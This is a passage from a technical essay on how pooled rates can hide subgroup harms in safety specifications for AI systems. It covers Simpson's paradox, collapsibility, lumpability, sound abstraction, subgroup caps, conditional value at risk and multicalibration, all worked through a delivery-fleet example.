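These inequalities apply to true rates, but a company observes crash counts, which vary by chance. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year, its pooled rate fell from 6 to 5 crashes per million miles, and the margin is 0.8. The fall exceeds the margin by 0.2, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.33, so the company should want a larger excess before claiming that any road became safer.

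### Differences, ratios and odds

When a specification compares two rates, the choice of measure can matter even if the mix is fixed. Good and Mittal (1987), in *The Amalgamation and Geometry of Two-by-Two Contingency Tables*, studied what they named the amalgamation paradox, in which a pooled comparison falls outside the range of the subgroup comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they proved that a fixed mix prevents this for the difference between two rates, their ratio and three other measures. It doesn't prevent it for the odds ratio.

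The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4. The *odds ratio* is the odds under one policy divided by the odds under another. Crashes are so rare that their odds and probability per mile are nearly equal. The difference matters for common events, such as a van having at least one scrape in a year.

Suppose half of the company's vans work on motorways and half in the city, in both years:

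| | Vans with a scrape, before | Vans with a scrape, after | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway vans | 20% | 50% | +30 points | 2.5 | 4 |
| City vans | 50% | 80% | +30 points | 1.6 | 4 |
| All vans | 35% | 65% | +30 points | 1.86 | 3.45 |

The odds of a scrape quadrupled in both groups but grew by a factor of only 3.45 for the fleet as a whole, even though the mix of groups didn't change and there was no error. A rise of 30 percentage points multiplies the odds by less when it is centred on 50% than when it is centred nearer to 0% or 100%, and pooling the two groups centres the rise on 50%.

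If a specification required the odds ratio to be at most 3.5, the fleet would meet it while both groups violated it. With a fixed mix, this can't happen with a cap on the difference or the ratio. For example, if the pooled ratio is at most 2, at least one group's ratio is at most 2.

When the mix is fixed, the odds ratio always gives the right direction of change, because it is above 1 exactly when the rate has risen. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay use this fact to restate Simpson's paradox exactly, as a case where both subgroups' odds ratios are on the same side of 1 and the pooled odds ratio isn't.

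Statisticians call a measure *collapsible* if its value for the whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups, with positive weights. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) credits Greenland and colleagues (1999) with the result that the difference between two risks is *directly* collapsible, meaning the weights are the subgroups' shares of the population.

The ratio is also collapsible, but with different weights. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (2016) shows that each subgroup's weight is its share of the people who would have had the outcome without the treatment. For the fleet at its old mix, each subgroup's weight is its share of the old crashes. Motorways had 100 of the 600 crashes and a rate ratio of 1.5, while the city had 500 and a ratio of 1.2. The weighted average is (1/6) × 1.5 + (5/6) × 1.2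 = 1.25, which matches 7.5/6. Weighting by miles would incorrectly give 1.35.

In the scrape example, no weighted average of the subgroup odds ratios can equal the pooled odds ratio, because both subgroup ratios are 4 and the pooled ratio is not. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) avoids this problem by using geometric means of the odds. The geometric mean of the two groups' odds is √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5 before the change and √(1 × 4) = 2 after it, so the ratio is 4. This matches the subgroups, but it no longer describes the number of vans with scrapes, which is probably what the company and its insurers care about.

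Engineers can encounter the problem without choosing the odds ratio, because logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, estimates odds ratios within subgroups. For this reason, *Regression and Causality* (2020) advises against using it to estimate effects on a whole population. With the scrape data, a logistic regression that included the van's type of work would estimate an odds ratio of 4, and one that left it out would estimate 3.45. The two groups are equally common in both years, but an engineer might still take the gap as a sign of confounding.

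Whatever measure is used, ruling out a reversal requires knowing something about the mix. Rudas (2014), in *Directionally collapsible parameterizations of multivariate binary distributions*, shows that, under two simple assumptions, any measure that depends only on conditional distributions, as rates and odds ratios do, can reverse direction when groups are combined, so a measure that can't reverse must depend on how many cases received each treatment.

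Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan describe an alternative from Rudas that compares successes minus failures under each treatment. These differences add up across subgroups, so a reversal is impossible. But among the women in Simpson's table, 12 treated patients recovered and 15 didn't, for a score of −3, while 2 untreated patients recovered and 3 didn't, for a score of −1. The treatment looks worse for women by this measure, although treated women recovered at a higher rate, because many more women were treated than untreated.

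### The conditions compared

Each condition in the table is sufficient by itself. "Old" and "new" refer to the two periods or policies under comparison.

| Condition | What the verifier has to know | What it excludes | Why the fleet fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix | The shares are equal; no rates | A reversal for that partition, and a pooled difference or ratio outside the subgroup range | The motorway share rose from 50% to 90% |
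| No shift towards safer subgroups (two subgroups) | The direction of the shift and which subgroup is safer | A hidden deterioration | Miles moved to the safer roads |
| Rates that do not overlap | Bounds on the subgroup rates; no mix | A reversal under any mix | Old rates of 2 to 10 overlap new rates of 3 to 12 |
| Equal subgroup rates in one period | That the subgroups were equally dangerous in that period | A reversal under any mix | The rates differ in both years |
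| Crashes grew more in every subgroup than miles did in any | Growth in crashes and miles by subgroup | A hidden deterioration | City crashes shrank to 0.24 times their old number; motorway miles grew to 1.8 times theirs |
| Pooled rate fell by more than *ds* | A limit on the share of miles moved, and the span of the old or new rates | No subgroup having improved | The fall was 2.1 and the smaller margin is 3.2 |
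| New pooled rate below *q* times the old one | The old and new shares; no subgroup rates | No subgroup having improved | The new rate is 3.9 and the threshold is 1.2 |

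## When a model of averages predicts correctly

The conditions that exclude a reversal apply to figures from two periods or two policies. A verifier proves claims about the future, so its world model has to run forward in time. The population's mix can change during that run, even if nobody reroutes a van or reclassifies a road, because the most dangerous members often drop out first.

### A failure rate that falls on its own

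Suppose the delivery company buys 1,000 vans and scraps each one when its brakes fail. Half of the vans have good brakes, which fail at a rate of 0.1 a year, and half have faulty ones, which fail at a rate of 0.5 a year. These rates are constant, so no van becomes safer or more dangerous with age. After *t* years, on average, a fraction e^(−0.1t) of the good vans and e^(−0.5t) of the faulty ones are still on the road. The pooled failure rate weights the two rates by the vans that remain:

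R(t) = [0.1 × e^(−0.1t) + 0.5 × e^(−0.5t)] / [e^(−0.1t) + e^(−0.5t)]

| Years | Good vans left | Faulty vans left | Pooled failure rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 452 | 303 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 370 | 112 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 303 | 41 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 184 | 3 | 0.11 |

The pooled rate halves in five years, although no van has become safer, because the faulty vans fall from 50% of the fleet to 12%.

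*Heterogeneity's ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes the same selection in people, animals and machines. Vaupel and Yashin warn that anyone who assumes individuals follow the population's pattern may recommend the wrong policy if the policy's effect depends on how individuals respond. For example, if the company had handed maintenance to an AI system on the first day, the records would seem to show that the system had halved brake failures. A manager who then ordered 1,000 more vans from the same supplier and assumed a rate of 0.15 would expect about 137 failures in their first year, but there would be about 244 on average.

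If every van's rate is constant, the pooled rate falls at a speed exactly equal to the variance of the rates among the vans still on the road. At the start, both rates are 0.2 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.04 and the pooled rate is falling by 0.04 a year. If every van's rate instead rises by the same amount each year, the pooled rate changes by that rise minus the variance.

So the pooled rate can fall while every van gets worse. If wear raises each van's rate by 0.02 a year, then after five years the good vans fail at a rate of 0.2 and the faulty ones at 0.6, but the pooled rate is only 0.25. The pooled rate starts to climb after about 4.4 years and is still below 0.30 after nine years. Vaupel and Yashin make the general point in *The Deviant Dynamics* that individuals' death rates increase faster than the death rate observed for their cohort.

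### Lumpability

An engineer might model these vans by tracking only the number still working and using one failure probability for all of them. Whether this model is accurate depends on a condition from the theory of *Markov chains*, which are models that move between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell set out the condition in a 1960 textbook.

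Divide the chain's states into blocks. The partition is *lumpable* if, for any two different blocks A and B, every state in A has the same probability of moving into B in one step. The blocks then form a Markov chain themselves:

1. Let xᵢ be the probability that the chain is in state *i* of block A, and let *p* be the probability, the same for every state in A, of moving into B.
2. The probability of being in A and then moving into B is the sum of xᵢp over the states in A, which is *p* times the sum of the xᵢ.
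3. That sum is the total probability of being in A, so it makes no difference how the probability is spread within the block.

A single van has three states: working with good brakes, working with faulty brakes, and scrapped. The engineer's model merges the first two, but this partition is not lumpable, because a van with good brakes has a 9.5% chance of being scrapped within a year and a van with faulty brakes has a 39.3% chance. The merged model gives every working van the same chance of failing within a year, but in the actual fleet the chance is 24% for a new van and 13% for one that has lasted five years. Merging vans of different colours would not cause this error, as long as paint doesn't affect brakes.

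Lumpability can also justify a model of totals. A model that tracked 1,000 vans separately, each either working or scrapped, would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, far too many for any verifier to list. A model with two counts, the good vans left and the faulty vans left, has 251,001 states and is just as accurate, because vans with the same kind of brakes are interchangeable. Adding the two counts together reduces this to 1,001 states but introduces the error.

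Real vans are never exactly alike, so engineers need an approximate version. If the merged model's transition probabilities are within ε of the true ones in total variation distance for every state in each block, then after *n* steps the model's probability for any set of blocks is wrong by at most *n*ε. Each step adds an error of at most ε, and running the model forward can't enlarge earlier errors.

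This guarantee is useful only when the merged states are similar. If the two kinds of brakes failed at rates of 0.29 and 0.31, their chances of failing within a year would be 25.2% and 26.7%. A model that used the midpoint would have an ε of about 0.007, so its error after five years would be at most 3.7 percentage points. With rates of 0.1 and 0.5, the guarantee is only that the error is at most 75 points. The actual error is about 10 points, since the merged model predicts that 25% of the vans will last five years, but 34% do.

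### Sound abstraction

When states differ too much to merge under a single failure rate, an engineer can use a range of rates instead. This is the idea behind sound abstraction, which Dalrymple and colleagues define formally by a relation that links each state of the detailed model to the states that can represent it in the simplified one. Running the detailed model for one step and then simplifying the result must give an outcome that the simplified model allows when it takes the step from the simplified starting state.

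For the vans, the simplified model has one variable, the number working, and lets the failure rate take any value between 0.1 and 0.5 at any moment. The fleet's pooled rate always stays in that range, so the model includes the fleet's actual behavior. A verifier can prove that the expected number of vans left after five years is between 82 and 607, which is correct but loose, since the true figure is 344. The verifier can't prove that the pooled rate will stay at or below 0.30, although it will, because the model also allows the rate to climb to 0.5. Failing to prove a safety bound in a sound abstraction is therefore only weak evidence that the real system is unsafe.

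Extra knowledge can tighten the bounds. If the company buys no more vans and each van's rate is constant, the pooled rate can only fall from 0.30. The engineer can then narrow the range to between 0.1 and 0.30, which raises the lower bound from 82 vans to 223. But the narrower range may be unsound once the company buys replacements, since new faulty vans can push the pooled rate back up.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety the models would provide if they worked. They consider Level 4, which requires models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics, very ambitious because of the computation involved. They suggest similar ranges for human behaviour, and would allow a system to combine a strict model of its own machinery with a looser one of the people around it. A fleet model's range of 0.1 to 0.5 would probably come from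 brake tests, so the guarantee would be only as reliable as the tests.

A model with one count, like any model of totals, contains no information about who is at risk. A driver who keeps the same faulty van has a 92% chance of a brake failure within five years, compared with 39% in a good van. To build the model, the engineer had to know that no van's rate exceeds 0.5, and that fact is more useful to a driver than any theorem about how many vans are left.

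### What it means to change a total

A world model for an AI system must also predict the effects of the system's actions. This is difficult with totals because many different actions can change a total by the same amount.

Suppose the fleet's crash rates stay at 3 per million miles on motorways and 12 in the city. In a quiet month the vans drive 5 million miles on each type of road and have 75 crashes. In a busy month they drive 13 million miles on motorways and 7 million in the city and have 123 crashes. A model fitted to the monthly totals would predict 4.8 more crashes for every extra million miles and match both crash totals exactly.

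The company then decides to add 10 million miles to a quiet month. It will have 120 more crashes if all of those miles are in the city, and 30 more if they are all on motorways. If it adds 15 million motorway miles and removes 5 million city miles, the total also rises by 10 million, but crashes fall by 15. The model predicts 48 more crashes in all three cases. The records are misleading in the same way as if a confounder influenced both mileage and crashes, but there is no confounder, because the season affects crashes only through the miles driven.

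Economists often handle confounding with an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the supposed cause but affects the outcome only through it. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method generally doesn't work when the cause is an aggregate. For example, fuel prices might serve as an instrument for mileage. If a price rise removes four motorway miles for every city mile, the method again gives 4.8 crashes per million miles, whatever the company plans to do.

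Tsao and colleagues argue that the effect of an aggregate is undefined until someone specifies how a change in it is divided among its parts. In their example, a unit of one part adds 1 to the outcome and a unit of the other adds 2. If the total rises by one unit, with *d* of it in the first part and 1 − *d* in the second, the outcome rises by 2 − *d*. Their instrument moves both parts equally, so the standard estimate converges to 1.5 as data accumulates, and 1.5 is correct only if *d* is 0.5.

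They find two main situations in which the estimate is right. In the first, *proportional aggregation*, every part has the same effect per unit of the total, so it doesn't matter how the total is divided among the parts. For the fleet, motorways and city streets would have to be equally dangerous. For schooling and wages, extra time in kindergarten would have to raise earnings as much as extra time in high school. In the second, which they call highly contrived, the intervention divides the change among the parts exactly as the instrument does.

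Some researchers assume instead that an intervention would reproduce the mix normally observed at the new total. Tsao and colleagues cite VanderWeele and Hernán (2013) and Zhu and colleagues (2024) as taking roughly this approach. For the fleet, it would mean adding miles in the same mix as in a busy month, and 4.8 would then be correct. Tsao and colleagues caution that the records may contain no example of the new total, and that any confounding in the usual mix may remain.

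Even the direction of cause and effect can depend on how someone changes an average. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives a toy model with two pairs of variables. In one pair, X₁ determines Y₁ (Y₁ = X₁), and in the other, Y₂ determines X₂ (X₂ = Y₂). The model also includes the average of the two X variables and the average of the two Y variables.

For example, let X be the number of police patrols in a district and Y the number of crashes that the police record. In District 1, each extra patrol records one more crash. In District 2, the police chief schedules one patrol for every recorded crash. If a mayor adds two patrols in District 1, the averages of X and Y across the two districts both rise by 1, so patrols appear to cause recorded crashes. If the mayor instead adds two patrols in District 2, the average of X still rises by 1, but the average of Y doesn't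 change. If a new van depot causes two more recorded crashes in District 2, both averages rise by 1, but here the crashes are the cause.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the causal direction between such averages depends on the available actions as well as the system. In their traffic example, a strict speed limit reduces traffic on a road partly by sending drivers to other roads, whereas better public transport reduces it without that side effect.

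They consider treating only the things people can directly control, the "knobs", as causes, but object that this gives up on understanding what happens inside the system. That understanding matters for science, but much less for a verifier. A world model has to predict what follows from the AI system's outputs, which for the routing system are particular routes for particular vans. An engineer can avoid the ambiguity by giving the model those routes as inputs, rather than an action such as "reduce total miles".

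### When an average can stand in for its parts

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, ask when a detailed causal model and a simplified one agree about the effects of interventions. They start with the example of total cholesterol. Trials of different diets reached opposite conclusions about its effect on heart disease because it has both harmful and protective parts.

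They call a simplified model an *exact transformation* if acting in the detailed model and then simplifying gives the same probabilities as simplifying and then taking the corresponding action. Their theorem about averages has three conditions:

- The model is linear, so each outcome is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise.
- Every cause has the same total effect, *a*, when one adds up its effects on all the outcomes.
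- People can set all the causes at once, all the outcomes at once, or both, but never only some of the causes or some of the outcomes.

With *n* causes and *m* outcomes, the average outcome is then *an*/*m* times the average cause, plus noise. Each cause contributes *a* times its value to the sum of the outcomes, so apart from noise that sum is *a* times the sum of the causes, or *an* times their average. Dividing by *m* gives the average outcome. The printed theorem mistakenly has *a*/*m*. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) restates it with the correct coefficient.

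Suppose the company uses two routes that both pass through two districts. Every million miles on Route 1 brings 4 crashes in District 1 and 2 in District 2. Every million miles on Route 2 brings 1 crash in District 1 and 5 in District 2. Each route adds 6 crashes per million miles in total, so the average number of crashes per district is 6 × 2/2 = 6 times the average mileage per route, in millions. The company can drive 10 million miles on either route:

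| | Crashes in District 1 | Crashes in District 2 | Average per district |
|---|---|---|---|
| All miles on Route 1 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| All miles on Route 2 | 10 | 50 | 30 |

The model of averages correctly predicts 30 in both cases, but District 2 has two and a half times as many crashes under one plan as under the other.

The third condition is also demanding. If the company fixed the mileage on Route 1 and let Route 2 vary with demand, the average mileage would still vary, so no single average could represent what the company had done. *From Local to Cluster* (Li, 2026) includes this restriction by defining a group's effect as the effect of setting every variable in the group.

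Beckers and Halpern consider Rubenstein and colleagues' definition too permissive. Under it, for example, two unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other if each has only one possible outcome and nobody can intervene. They propose several stricter definitions and expect *constructive abstraction* to be the most useful in practice. It sorts the detailed variables into blocks, computes one coarse variable from each block, and may discard one leftover block. The coarse model must correctly predict the effect of every possible intervention on its own variables. They say that grouping variables makes sense only if the members of each group "work the same way" under the interventions that people can make.

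In one of their examples, a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements in a referendum with 99 voters. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond alike. A model of the three groups' vote totals then correctly predicts the effect of the advertisements. But nothing in that model clearly corresponds to changing one particular person's vote, so the abstraction works only because the campaign can't do that.

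A routing system that sends the same instruction to every van of one kind resembles the campaign. If it can also redirect vans one at a time, a model of totals may be unable to represent those actions. An engineer who reuses an old fleet model for a more capable system should therefore check whether the model's variables can represent the system's new actions.

An algorithm can find the blocks, so they don't have to come from an engineer's judgement. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) put two detailed states in the same class only if they have the same causal effect, a rule much like lumpability. They tested their algorithm on a simulated experiment in which 100 neurons responded to 10,000 images. Some images contained a horizontal bar, some a vertical bar, some both and some neither. The algorithm recovered these four classes and the four matching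 types of response, and it ignored a strong rhythm in half of the neurons that was unrelated to the images. Grouping the responses by how similar they looked would have split each true class in two.

Chalupka and colleagues designed ideal data for which they knew the right answer, so the result shows only that the method can work. They also prove that, apart from unusual coincidences, states that predict the same outcomes in ordinary records have the same causal effects. An experimenter can therefore use the records to group states, then test one state from each group. A delivery company, for example, might group its vans by what happens when the system sends them into the city, rather than by make or depot.

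### Splitting an epidemic model into groups

Epidemiologists often use *compartmental models*, which count how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered and predict how many move between these compartments. The simplest version treats everyone as average. To account for differences between people, modelers usually give each group its own compartments. A small example shows the benefits and drawbacks of doing this.

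Suppose that half of a town's residents are "busy" and have three times as many contacts as the "quiet" half. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, one case leads on average to these new cases:

| | New busy cases | New quiet cases | All new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One busy case | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| One quiet case | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The total number of cases is not enough to predict the next total. Twenty cases lead to 48 if they are all busy people, to 16 if they are all quiet people, and to 32 if they are evenly divided. But after one round of infection, there are always three busy cases for every quiet one, and the total then doubles each round, so the 32 cases lead to 64 and then 128. A one-group model in which each case infects two others therefore fits the early records almost perfectly.

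The models disagree later. In the one-group model, the share *z* of people who eventually catch the disease solves z = 1 − e^(−2z), which gives 80%. In the two-group model, a quiet person escapes infection with probability e^(−θ) and a busy person with probability e^(−3θ), where θ measures the total exposure of a quiet person over the whole epidemic. Because busy people account for three-quarters of all contacts, θ solves:

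θ = 0.8 × [0.75 × (1 − e^(−3θ)) + 0.25 × (1 − e^(−θ))]

The solution is about 0.585, so 83% of busy people and 44% of quiet people catch the disease, which is 63% of the town. The one-group model's figure of 80% is too high for the town because busy people tend to catch the disease early and then become immune, much as the faulty vans leave the fleet first. It is also nearly twice the risk to a quiet person.

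The one-group model is even less useful for planning a vaccination campaign. Suppose the town has enough of a fully protective vaccine for a quarter of its residents:

| Who receives the vaccine | New cases per case, once the ratio of busy to quiet cases settles |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0 |
| A quarter of each group | 1.5 |
| Half of the busy people | 1.1 |
| Half of the quiet people | 1.9 |

"Vaccinate 25%" is therefore as ambiguous as "add 10 million miles". To bring the figure down to 1, the town would have to vaccinate half of its residents if it chose them at random, but about 28% if it chose only busy people.

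The split adds compartments and, above all, numbers to estimate. With *g* groups, a model needs 3*g* compartments and *g*² transmission numbers, one for each pair of infecting and infected groups. Two groups need 6 compartments and 4 transmission numbers, while 16 age bands, 10 regions and 2 vaccination statuses make 320 groups, which need 960 compartments and 102,400 transmission numbers. Modellers can greatly reduce the last figure by assuming, as this example does, that people meet each other in proportion to how many contacts they have. That assumption would be wrong in a town where busy people mostly meet other busy people.

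Researchers can't get the missing numbers from early case totals, because a one-group model fits those totals as well as a two-group model does. They need to find out who infected whom, or survey people about their contacts. Verification can take even more work if the verifier has to check every possible state. A town of 1,000 people has 501,501 possible combinations of susceptible, infected and recovered people. Splitting the town into two groups of 500 raises that number to almost 16 billion.

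An engineer can limit these drawbacks by splitting the population only where the differences are large and using a range for the differences that remain. Suppose the company inspects its vans and finds that good brakes fail at rates between 0.09 and 0.11 a year and faulty ones at rates between 0.45 and 0.55. A sound abstraction with a separate count for each kind would guarantee that, on average, between 320 and 372 vans are left after five years. The model with one count guarantees only between 82 and 607. The separate counts would also guarantee that, on average, between 32 and 53 of the original 500 faulty vans are left.

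## Bounds that hold for many subgroups, or for each person

A world model with separate counts for good and faulty brakes lets a verifier prove a bound for each kind of van, but only if the specification requires one. If the specification caps only the pooled rate, the company can meet the cap by reducing harm wherever that is easiest. Other kinds of bound prevent this, but they need more data, and some protect people less than they seem to.

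### A cap in each named subgroup

The most direct approach is to name the subgroups and apply the same cap to each. Suppose the cap is one crash in 10,000 journeys, and the old town is one of the subgroups. If the true crash rate there were *p*, the chance of *n* journeys in a row without a crash would be (1 − p)ⁿ. A company that wants 95% confidence needs this chance to be at most 5% when *p* is at the cap:

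(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 crash-free journeys in the old town. If only 1% of its journeys go there and it observes journeys at random, it needs about 3 million in total. A fleet that makes 10 million journeys a year would make that many in under four months, but the developer of a new system may have no fleet. Sending test vans to the old town reduces the total to about 30,000, provided the test journeys resemble ordinary ones.

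A test that allows no crashes often fails good systems. A system with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the cap, would pass in one subgroup about 74% of the time. With 20 subgroups, it would pass all the tests about once in 400 attempts. The company could instead observe 77,500 journeys in each subgroup and allow up to three crashes. This gives the same 95% confidence, and the good system would pass all 20 tests about 85% of the time.

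Testing 20 subgroups doesn't weaken the guarantee if the company deploys the system only when all of them pass, because a subgroup that breaks the cap still has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the company instead deploys the system in whichever subgroups pass, it has up to 20 chances to deploy in one that breaks the cap. Keeping the overall risk of that mistake at 5% would take about 60,000 crash-free journeys in each subgroup.

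Safety tests of language models are often far smaller. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, used a tool from the testing company Aymara to send each model 25 prompts in each of ten safety domains. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Domain averages varied much more, from 24.3% for privacy and impersonation to 95.7% for misinformation, so a model's overall score is a poor guide to its score in any one domain. But 25 prompts are too few for a firm conclusion about one model in one domain, because a model that passed all 25 could still fail up to 11% of similar prompts, at 95% confidence.

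### A loss hidden by an overall gain

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found a case where caps on named subgroups would have helped. They trained three small language models to give less gender-biased answers, then tested them on questions about age, religion, physical appearance and other characteristics from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark about social stereotypes. Half of BBQ's questions include enough information to identify the right answer, and the other half are ambiguous, so the right answer is that one can't tell. In one ambiguous question, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model is asked which of them is a good teacher.

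After training on 3,847 gender questions, all three models were more accurate overall on every characteristic. The table shows their accuracy on questions about physical appearance.

| | All questions | Ambiguous context | Clear context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% → 75.1% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 65.7% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5% → 80.7% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

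Llama also became less accurate on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (73.4% to 67.8%) and disability (50.8% to 46.8%), although its overall accuracy rose for both characteristics.

Paraschou and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, but it isn't a full reversal, because accuracy on the clear questions improved. A full reversal was almost impossible because the benchmark has equal numbers of clear and ambiguous questions, which nearly fixes the mix. Requiring that accuracy not fall on either kind of question would still have exposed the loss on the ambiguous ones.

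The evidence that gender training caused the loss is weaker. Paraschou and colleagues didn't compare their models with ones trained on unrelated questions, and they acknowledge that their models may have learned the benchmark's format as well as its content. They also measured accuracy rather than the direction of the errors, so it isn't clear that the extra wrong guesses followed stereotypes. Mistral gave more answers in the required format after training, which could have distorted its percentages. But its number of correct answers to the ambiguous questions about appearance fell from about 672 to 612 out of 788, so the fall is real. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

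### The worst-off share

Named subgroups protect only people whom somebody thought to name. A specification can instead cap the average risk of the worst-off share *a* of the population, whoever they are. People in finance call this average the *conditional value at risk*. It equals the highest average risk in any subgroup that makes up at least a share *a* of the population, so one cap covers all of those subgroups at once. For the fleet, where the population consists of miles, the proof is:

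1. Rank all miles by risk, and let W be the riskiest share *a*. W is itself a subgroup of the required size, so the highest subgroup average is at least W's.
2. Take any subgroup G that makes up at least a share *a*. Removing its safest miles until its share is exactly *a* can't lower its average.
3. Any mile in the trimmed G but outside W is no riskier than any mile in W but outside G, and there are equally many of each. Swapping them turns G into W without lowering the average, so G's average was at most W's.

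The table applies this to the fleet whose rates rose from 2 to 3 on motorways and from 10 to 12 in the city, while the motorways' share of miles grew from 50% to 90%.

| Worst-off share of miles | Average rate before | Average rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 12 |
| 20% | 10 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 6 | 3.9 |

This fleet would fail an absolute cap of 7 on the worst-off 10%, although its pooled rate is 3.9. Comparison with the previous year is less reliable. The worst-off 20% appear to have improved even though driving got worse on both types of road, because half of that group's miles are now on motorways. The comparison shows the deterioration only if the worst-off fraction, *a*, is below about 13%.

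A verifier can bound the average risk of the worst-off share *a* of miles without ranking every mile. For any threshold *c*, let *E* be the average, over all miles, of the amount by which a mile's risk exceeds *c* (counting zero if it doesn't). The average risk of the worst-off share is then at most c + E/a, because each mile's risk is at most *c* plus its excess, and the worst-off miles can't contain more than the total excess over all miles. With a threshold of 0, the bound for the worst-off 10% is 3.9/0.1 = 39, the same as dividing the pooled rate by the share. With a threshold of 3, it is 3 + 0.9/0.1 = 12, which equals their actual average risk.

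The bound is weaker for groups smaller than *a*. If the worst-off 10% of miles have an average crash rate of 12, a lane with 1% of the miles could have a rate of 120, provided the other miles in that 10% had no crashes.

The ranking must also use risks estimated before each journey. If the company ranked journeys by whether they ended in a crash, the worst-off 1% of its 10 million journeys would include all 390 crashes. The average would be 390 in 100,000, which is simply 100 times the pooled rate. The bound therefore depends on how accurate the risk estimates are, and estimates that treat all city streets alike can't reveal a dangerous lane.

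### Overlapping subgroups

A company could cap the crash rate at 7 on motorways, in the city, by day and by night. Suppose it drives 25 million miles in each combination of road and time:

| | Day | Night | Day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| City streets | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| All roads | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The fleet meets all four caps, although half of its miles have a rate of 12. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe the same pattern in decisions about people. Their example is a system that approves all black men and all white women but nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the system approves half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women or white men.

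One proposal requires approximately equal treatment across a very large family of subgroups that simple rules can define, such as every combination of protected characteristics. With 18 yes-or-no characteristics, there are already 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. The proposal excludes subgroups that can be identified only in hindsight, such as the people the system misjudged.

The amount of data needed grows only slowly with the number of combinations, because each case provides information about many subgroups. A number of cases proportional to d/ε² can be enough to estimate all 2ᵈ combinations of *d* characteristics to within ε. But ε is measured as a share of the whole population, so for a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population, the error in its own rate can be 100 times as large.

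Finding the subgroup with the worst treatment is harder than collecting the data. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a standard machine learning problem, finding a simple rule that predicts slightly better than chance when no rule fits the data perfectly. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case, even for simple rules, but common learning methods often do well in practice. Kearns and colleagues used such methods in a game between a learner, which proposes a classifier, and an auditor, which looks for the subgroup that the classifier treats worst. On a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected characteristics, the game produced classifiers that had approximately equal false positive rates across a large family of subgroups and were still useful.

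A heuristic auditor is less useful to a verifier than to a developer, because it can show that a subgroup breaks the cap but can't show that none does.

### Multicalibration

If a world model predicts a risk for each journey, a company can ask for the predictions to be accurate in many subgroups at once. A predictor is *calibrated* if the journeys to which it assigns a given risk end in a crash at that rate. It is *multicalibrated* if this also holds within every subgroup in a chosen family. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) introduced the idea and showed that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any collection of large subgroups. The predictor need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the subgroups.

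Multicalibration lets a verifier carry a bound on predicted risk over to actual risk in each subgroup. Suppose a subgroup makes up a share *s* of all journeys and the predictor's multicalibration error is at most ε:

1. For each predicted value *v*, add up predicted minus actual crashes over the subgroup's journeys with that prediction, and divide by the number of journeys in the whole population. An error of at most ε means that the sizes of these gaps add up to at most ε.
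2. The gaps themselves add up to *s* times the difference between the subgroup's average predicted risk and its actual crash rate.
3. Hence that difference is at most ε/s.

If a verifier proves that a subgroup's average predicted risk is at most the cap minus ε/s, then the subgroup's actual rate is at most the cap. This holds only while new journeys resemble those used for calibration. If the AI system changes the routes, it may also change the risks, and the predictor would need new data.

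With an ε of 0.01, the predictions for a subgroup with 10% of the journeys can be wrong by 10 percentage points on average. For a subgroup with 1% of the journeys, the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Reducing that bound to one point requires an ε of 0.0001.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that multicalibration needs 1/ε³ cases in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while ordinary calibration needs only 1/ε². With an ε of 0.0001, that is a trillion cases instead of 100 million. The original algorithm required up to 1/ε⁷. Adding subgroups to the family takes little extra data, since the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups. The 1/ε³ lower bound holds even for small families that grow only slowly as ε shrinks. If the family is fixed, 1/ε² is enough, but the constant can be large. Twenty overlapping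 subgroups, for example, can divide a population into about a million cells, each of which may need its own estimate.

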